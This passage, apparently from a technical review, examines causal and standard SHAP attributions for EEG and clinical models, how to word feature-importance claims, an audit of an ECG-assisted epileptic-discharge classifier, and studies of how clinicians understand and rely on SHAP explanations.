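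This is a failure only if the SHAP values are meant to identify what causes $X$. The model does predict $X$ from $M$, and interventional SHAP would also give $M$ the full 0.357. Knowing the causal graph better cannot turn an explanation of this model into an explanation of the disease, because the model's output depends on $M$ even though the disease does not.

do-Shapley values can avoid this by explaining the outcome directly. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, prove that a feature which does not affect the outcome, directly or indirectly, gets a value of zero. In the benzodiazepine example, beta power gets zero if the outcome is the disorder. If an analyst uses the same method to explain the model, the model's output replaces the disorder as $Y$. Beta power does affect that output, so it gets credit again.

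The do-Shapley value of zero for beta power depends on the graph. If an analyst mistakenly draws a single arrow from beta power to the disorder, the expected outcome after setting beta power to high is 0.76, and the do-Shapley value is +0.26, the same as the ordinary SHAP value. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the calculation.

Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to errors in the causal graph. It allows hidden confounders only if the graph and the remaining data still determine every effect the calculation needs. Their main advance is practical, since they train one causal model to simulate every coalition, while earlier versions needed a separate formula for each. In a test with 100 features, explaining one case took about 21 minutes. The experiments that measured accuracy used the correct graph, so they show how well the method estimates the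 values but not how often researchers would draw the graph correctly.

A causal graph is awkward to draw for scalp EEG because the voltage at an electrode is a measurement and has no effect on a disease. Any arrow to the outcome has to start at a source in the brain, which researchers can only estimate.

Urbaniak and colleagues report other problems with causal Shapley values. In the forward chain, the dose and the blood level receive the same credit, so the values don't distinguish a direct from an indirect cause. The researchers say the two should get different scores but admit that ranking the direct cause higher is only a convention. The values are also all zero when every variable is at its average, although the dose still affects drowsiness. Zero is correct for a method that explains departures from an average, but it gives no information about causation.

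Causal Shapley values can be undefined. In the paper's example, a bank usually checks credit only for men, and the features are gender, credit and whether the applicant failed a credit check. Bob is a man who failed his check. His values are undefined because calculating them requires the model's output for someone with good credit who failed the check, and no such person can exist. EEG tables that include power ratios have the same problem, but a neural network would still produce a number for the impossible combinations, so the analyst might not notice.

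Urbaniak and colleagues propose their own score, which compares what happened with simulated alternatives while holding some variables at their actual values. The score is zero for both features in the reversed chain. But it requires a fitted causal model that can simulate those alternatives, and few EEG studies could supply one.

### Learning the graph from data

In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid relying on an expert's graph. Their method, which differs from the one Urbaniak and colleagues tested under that name, starts with the PC algorithm. PC connects every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent once some of the others are known. It can determine the direction of some of the remaining connections, especially those that point into a collider. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each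 effect across the graphs that remain possible.

To fill in missing features, the method samples each one from a normal distribution whose mean depends on its causes. It computes Shapley values with this rule and multiplies each by a causal weight,

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|},$$

where $W_i$ is the estimated total effect of feature $i$ on the outcome. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

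Each weighted value combines a feature's contribution to the model's output with its estimated effect on the outcome. In the seizure example from the background section, features A and B had Shapley values of 0.40 and 0.30. If their estimated effects on the outcome were 0.1 and 0.3, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the final values would be 0.22 and 0.48. B would then rank first, although the model hasn't changed. The final values don't describe the model alone, and they aren't estimates of causal effects either.

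The rescaling can also badly distort the values when contributions have opposite signs. Suppose two unrelated features contribute 1.0 and −0.1 to a prediction and have causal weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted values are 0.10 and −0.09, which almost cancel, so rescaling them to the correct total of 0.9 gives 9.0 and −8.1. If the first feature's contribution doubles to 2.0, its final value falls from 9.0 to about 3.5. Ng and colleagues prove the consistency property for the values before rescaling and state that it still holds afterward, but this example contradicts that claim.

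The learned graph can also introduce errors. The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, which is rarely true of EEG channels. Data on beta power and a diagnosis alone could not show which affects the other, because either direction would produce the same association.

### Evidence for a causal claim

The strongest evidence of a causal effect comes from randomly assigning a treatment and measuring what follows. In *Diazepam alters the shape of alpha oscillations recorded from human cortex* (Opie, Schaworonkow and colleagues, 2026), healthy adults took 20 mg of diazepam in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart. The order varied between people, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. The shape of alpha waves changed after diazepam but not after the placebo.

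The analysis was weaker than the design because it did not compare diazepam directly with the placebo. Only 12 of the 15 people analyzed had data from both sessions, and the researchers could not match the brain sources between sessions, so they compared recordings before and after each pill. A clear change in one session and none in the other is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference.

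Such a trial shows that a drug affects the EEG. To find out whether beta power affects anxiety, researchers would have to change beta power and measure anxiety. A benzodiazepine is poorly suited to this because it also changes alpha and gamma power and acts on much of the brain. Brain stimulation may be more selective. Researchers could also use neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own beta power and learn to lower it, while a control group sees a display that does not depend on their own brain activity.

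Randomly assigning people to real or sham feedback would show whether the feedback reduces anxiety. Attributing the result to beta power requires assuming that the feedback affects anxiety only by changing beta power. Under that assumption, assignment is an instrumental variable. If the feedback lowers beta power by 2 units and anxiety by 1 point compared with sham, the estimated effect of beta power is half a point per unit. The assumption would fail if the feedback also taught people to relax.

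Some studies can estimate causal effects from variation that nobody randomised. If hospitals adopt a treatment at different times, researchers can compare changes in patients' outcomes between hospitals that have started and those that haven't. If doctors treat everyone above a certain blood pressure, researchers can compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise be similar. Each design has its own assumptions. For example, the hospital comparison relies on the assumption that outcomes would have followed similar trends without the treatment.

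Where none of this is possible, adjusting for measured confounders can support a more cautious claim. Researchers should publish the causal graph they assume, explain why they included each control variable, and name the confounders they could not measure. Szponar and colleagues come close to this for drug effects. They adjusted for hospital and year of recording, checked patients who took only one drug, and acknowledged that they could not always balance other medication between the groups.

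### Choosing what to test

Experiments are slow and expensive, and no laboratory can run a feedback trial for each of 80 band powers. A SHAP analysis can reduce them to a few candidates and suggest whether an effect has a threshold or depends on another feature, so attributions are useful even to someone interested only in causes. For example, researchers began to suspect that eye movements drove the fist-clenching model after seeing a relevance map, and this led to a retraining experiment.

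If beta power ranked first in importance in a model of anxiety, the easiest next step would be to check the medication records. Szponar and colleagues have also published an online database, BrainwavesRX, that shows whether a feature differs between people who take a given class of drug and those who don't. Researchers could then test whether beta power still separates patients from controls among people who take no medication. If it does, recordings from before the disorder began might show whether the difference in beta power preceded it. A feedback trial would make sense only after beta power had passed these checks.

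A candidate list should also include features that SHAP ranks low if there is a biological reason to suspect them, because SHAP can give all the importance to a mediator and none to the cause that acts through it. A feature that turns out not to be a cause may still be useful. In the benzodiazepine example, lowering beta power would not treat anxiety, but a clinic might use beta power to monitor how strongly the drug is acting.

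## Writing and judging a feature-importance claim

"Beta power was important in anxiety" could mean that a model used beta power, that beta power helps predict anxiety in new people, that anxious people have unusual beta power, or that beta power causes anxiety. SHAP values are direct evidence only of what the model used. Researchers who mean anything else need other evidence and should say which claim they are making.

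### Four strengths of claim

The sentences and numbers in this table come from an invented study.

| Claim | Model sentence | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the feature | "In this model, beta power at C3 had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in 60 people held out of training." | Interventional SHAP on held-out people, with the background data, output scale and estimator stated |
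| The feature helps predict in new people | "Adding beta power raised balanced accuracy in new people by 0.07 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12)." | Models retrained with and without the feature and its near-copies, compared on the same held-out people |
| The feature is associated with the condition | "Beta power was 15% higher in patients than in controls of similar age on the same medication (95% interval 4% to 26%)." | A comparison between people, corrected for the number of features tested |
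| The feature causes the condition | "Lowering beta power by neurofeedback reduced anxiety compared with sham feedback, assuming that the feedback acted only through beta power." | A randomised trial, or another design whose assumptions the researchers defend |

Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in any other row, including the rows above it. For example, a suppressor can improve prediction without being associated with the condition, and a real cause can have a SHAP value of zero if the model also receives a mediator.

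*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causal AI, makes the same distinction for medicine. It adds that an accurate model may have learned surprisingly little about the world, because medical data are full of correlations.

### Sentences that claim too much

Papers often treat an explanation of a model as a finding about the world, at least where researchers have counted. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and classified 42.5% as making problematic interpretations. Most papers described the direction or strength of a feature's effect, which is fine if the sentence is about the model.

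According to one of its sample sentences, people with larger SHAP values for a feature are more likely to have the outcome. This isn't necessarily true, because although a large SHAP value raises the model's score compared with the background, other features may lower it, and the score may be wrong. Another sample presents feature rankings to policymakers as evidence for strategies to improve the outcome, which is a causal claim.

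Sarpong and Commey list three statements from applied papers that attributions do not support without strong further assumptions. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. In the linear model from earlier sections, alpha power has a weight of 0.02 and a SHAP value of 0.20 when it is 10 units above average. Raising it by one more unit adds 0.02 to the output, not 0.20. Another unsupported statement is that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

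The third claim, that a feature caused the prediction, seems more defensible for interventional SHAP, because changing the input can change the program's output. But readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the patient. A clumsier but safer wording is "The score was higher than average partly because the alpha power entered was 30."

The most widely read parts of a paper, such as its title, also need cautious wording. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes its SHAP rankings as "hypothesis-generating and model-specific", which is right for a small cohort from one centre. But its title calls the same features "determinants", which suggests that they cause remission.

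### Auditing the epileptic-discharge study

*Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs*, the PLOS One study from the background section, is worth auditing because it is easy to misquote. It used 2,514 four-second epochs with confirmed discharges from 52 people. The five classes were scalp distributions: generalized, frontal, temporal, occipital and centro-parietal.

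The researchers computed 26 measures per channel. The 19 scalp channels gave 494 features, and two ECG electrodes, one on each arm, added 52 more. The ECG features were 9.5% of the total but accounted for 30.9% of the absolute SHAP attribution in CatBoost, a boosted-tree model.

That is more than three times an equal share, but there was no reason to expect equal shares, because neighbouring scalp electrodes share credit. The percentage also depends on the model. The researchers trained further models on all 29 recorded channels, and for those models an equal share for the two ECG electrodes would be 6.9%.

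| Model, all 29 channels | ECG share of attribution | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 31.6% | 90.1% |
| CatBoost | 21.7% | 94.4% |
| Extra trees | 10.7% | 88.5% |
| Logistic regression | 9.0% | 82.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 6.6% | 89.7% |

LDA, a simple linear classifier, classified only one fewer test epoch correctly than LightGBM, yet it gave the ECG about a fifth of the importance share that LightGBM did. Shares from such different models are not strictly comparable, but this strongly suggests that certain models rely heavily on the ECG even though the task does not require it.

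I have left two models out of this table: XGBoost and a single decision tree.

The paper prints identical attribution percentages for them in 53 of 55 rows, although their accuracies were 90.1% and 77.0%. This is probably a copying mistake.

The best model without ECG was LDA, with 88.89% accuracy, and the best with ECG was CatBoost, with 93.25%. Comparing these headline accuracies changes both the model and the inputs. Comparing each model with and without ECG is fairer, and the gains then differ a good deal between models.

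A paired test, usually an exact McNemar test here, would use the epochs that only one of the two models got right. The researchers had not kept all the predictions needed to run it, but the totals still limit what it could have found.

| Comparison on 252 test epochs | Correct without ECG | Correct with ECG | Possible p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model each time | 224 | 235 | 0.001 to 0.14 |
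| CatBoost both times | 219 | 235 | Below 0.001 to 0.03 |
| LDA both times | 224 | 229 | 0.06 to 0.58 |

CatBoost's gain would have been statistically significant at the 5% level regardless of how the errors overlapped, while LDA's could not have been. But the test treats the 252 epochs as independent even though they come from at most 52 people, so even a significant result for CatBoost would be little evidence that the gain holds for new patients.

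The bigger problem is that the data were not split by subject. With 48 epochs per person on average, a typical patient would have about 39 in the training set and five in the test set. If most of a patient's discharges have the same label, which is likely when they arise from one area, a model can score well by recognising the patient.

An ECG is well suited to that. The top-ranked feature, the "alpha-beta ratio" at the right-arm electrode, compares a heart signal's power at 8–13 Hz with its power at 13–30 Hz. This ratio is unrelated to brain rhythms and depends largely on the shape of the heartbeat, which differs between people. All eight classifiers that the researchers could compare improved when they added the ECG, but that would be expected if the models shared the same leak.

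The researchers acknowledge most of this. They say in the abstract that the results do not establish physiological localization, performance in unseen patients or a clinically validated ECG biomarker. They call the accuracy differences descriptive and recommend repeating the work with whole patients held out. They do claim that the fitted model used ECG features, and their evidence supports that. The main gap is that they do not name the SHAP estimator, the background data or the output scale.

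### Rewriting an overclaim

A press release or a later paper might summarise the study like this (the sentence is invented):

> ECG is a key biomarker of where epileptic discharges arise, contributing 31% of the diagnosis and improving accuracy from 88.9% to 93.3%.

The word "biomarker" implies an association that the study did not test across people. The phrase "where discharges arise" confuses a label for the scalp pattern with a source in the brain. The 31% is a share of absolute attribution. The study did not involve diagnosis, since every epoch already contained a confirmed discharge. The two accuracies come from different kinds of model.

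A correct version is longer:

In a CatBoost model that sorted confirmed discharges into five scalp patterns, two ECG electrodes accounted for 30.9% of the absolute SHAP attribution. The same type of model classified 86.9% of test epochs correctly without ECG and 93.3% with it. Because patients could appear in both the training and test sets, the ECG may have helped the model recognize individual patients, and its value for new patients is unknown.

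To find out, researchers could hold out one patient at a time and compare models with and without the ECG. They could also check how well the ECG features alone identify patients.

### How biomedical papers present SHAP

*CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) examined biomedical papers that appeared on PubMed in the first week of April 2024 and mentioned both SHAP and machine learning. Of the 33 accessible papers, 28 included a summary (beeswarm) plot and 6 included a dependence (scatter) plot.

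Among papers that showed only some of their features, 15% had used a feature-selection method. Most showed a round number of features, such as 10, 15 or 20. One week of papers is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because the software shows ten features by default.

Kim and colleagues' software package uses significance tests on the SHAP values to choose the number of features, and it describes the patterns in sentences. By default it picks a number between 10 and 20, so the choice is still partly arbitrary. The tests also need care with EEG, because treating repeated epochs as independent can make tiny differences significant. Even without that problem, a small p-value would describe only the fitted model. The researchers intend the package for early exploration, where these problems matter less.

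Studies also tend to report feature rankings without connecting them to a decision. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models for intensive care, found explanations in 64 studies, usually as a global ranking. Few studies linked them to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or what clinicians did.

### A ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten things that every study using additive attributions should report. They don't present the list as an agreed standard. It appears below, applied to the epileptic-discharge study.

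| What to report | Did the study report it? |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and the output explained | Mostly, but not whether the output was log-odds or probability |
| Features, grouping and changes made for display | Yes |
| Background data | No |
| Value function | No |
| Coalition or sampling strategy | No |
| Mathematical properties that hold | No |
| Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No |
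| Sanity check | No |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | No, although it compared models with and without ECG |
| Known problems that apply | Partly: patient identity, but not correlated features |

A paper can evidently draw careful conclusions and still omit details that another researcher would need to reproduce its SHAP values. These details need not take much space. Sarpong and Commey fit all ten answers into one paragraph in a worked example for a credit-risk model with 14 features.

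The sanity check is to randomize a model's weights, or train it on shuffled labels, and see whether the attributions change. Some gradient-based heat maps fail this check. Exact SHAP values depend directly on the model's outputs, so passing the check is less informative for them.

The list has a serious omission for EEG research because no item covers whether the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. Researchers should use the list alongside a checklist for the model itself, such as the EEG model card described earlier.

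### Can readers understand SHAP plots?

Clinicians can learn to read SHAP values for single patients. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 doctors, nurses and other clinicians real cases with and without SHAP values. The participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display that included them.

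Other readers have had more trouble understanding SHAP explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP, but several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds. SHAP explanations were significantly harder for them to understand when a case was near the model's decision boundary, which is often when a clinician would most want help.

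Jalali and colleagues also noticed in a trial run that people read their own ideas about feature names such as "crime rate" into the explanation, so they renamed the features F1 to F5. A neurologist who sees "frontal theta" at the top of a plot may well do the same. One clinician in the cardiovascular interviews was pleased that the top feature was the one they would have guessed, but a familiar feature at the top is weak evidence that either the model or the explanation is right.

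Preferences vary with the format too. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), both the general public and people with some medical training preferred a simpler method, occlusion-1, to SHAP, though much of that preference may have been for text over charts. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (2026), clinicians rated a SHAP heat map the most useful display for decisions about intubation.

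### Understanding and trust

Many studies treat higher trust as a success. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* showed 12 cardiologists written reports based on SHAP values from an ECG model, and 11 agreed that the reports increase trust. The paper calls the survey results strong validation of its approach, but a note on them more accurately calls them formative feedback, not clinical validation.

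If a model is bad, a good explanation should lower trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a model that recommended loans to men more often than to women. They compared six displays, including two SHAP plots. People who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they were more likely to notice that it was unfair. When the researchers made the model fairer, trust rose.

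In the same study, perceived and actual understanding had a correlation of only 0.33, which is a reason to be wary of asking people whether they understand. Watson and colleagues measured both, and the 235 correct answers they recorded are much better evidence than the participants' unanimous reports that SHAP had improved their understanding.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

People can read a plot correctly without making better decisions, and far fewer studies measure decisions than plot reading. A thesis by Orlowska tested SHAP and a tree-based explanation with clinicians who had to decide whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. The clinicians found SHAP easier to understand, but they followed the model's advice 86% of the time, although it classified only 50% of the cases correctly. If those figures cover the same cases, the clinicians must have followed at least 72% of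 the wrong predictions, even if they followed every right one. This doesn't show that SHAP caused the over-reliance, because the clinicians may have trusted the prediction itself.

A larger study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, tested explanations of skin-disease diagnoses. Its results may not carry over to SHAP because it used other kinds of explanation, such as text from language models. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI. They trusted the language models' explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague explanations more convincing.

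Clinicians resisted wrong advice better, but HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People also relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so it may help to ask for a first diagnosis before showing any AI output.

A useful trial of SHAP for EEG would randomly assign neurologists to see a model's predictions either alone or with SHAP plots. It would include a realistic number of wrong predictions and score the neurologists' final decisions. If the plots work, the neurologists who see them should reject more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.
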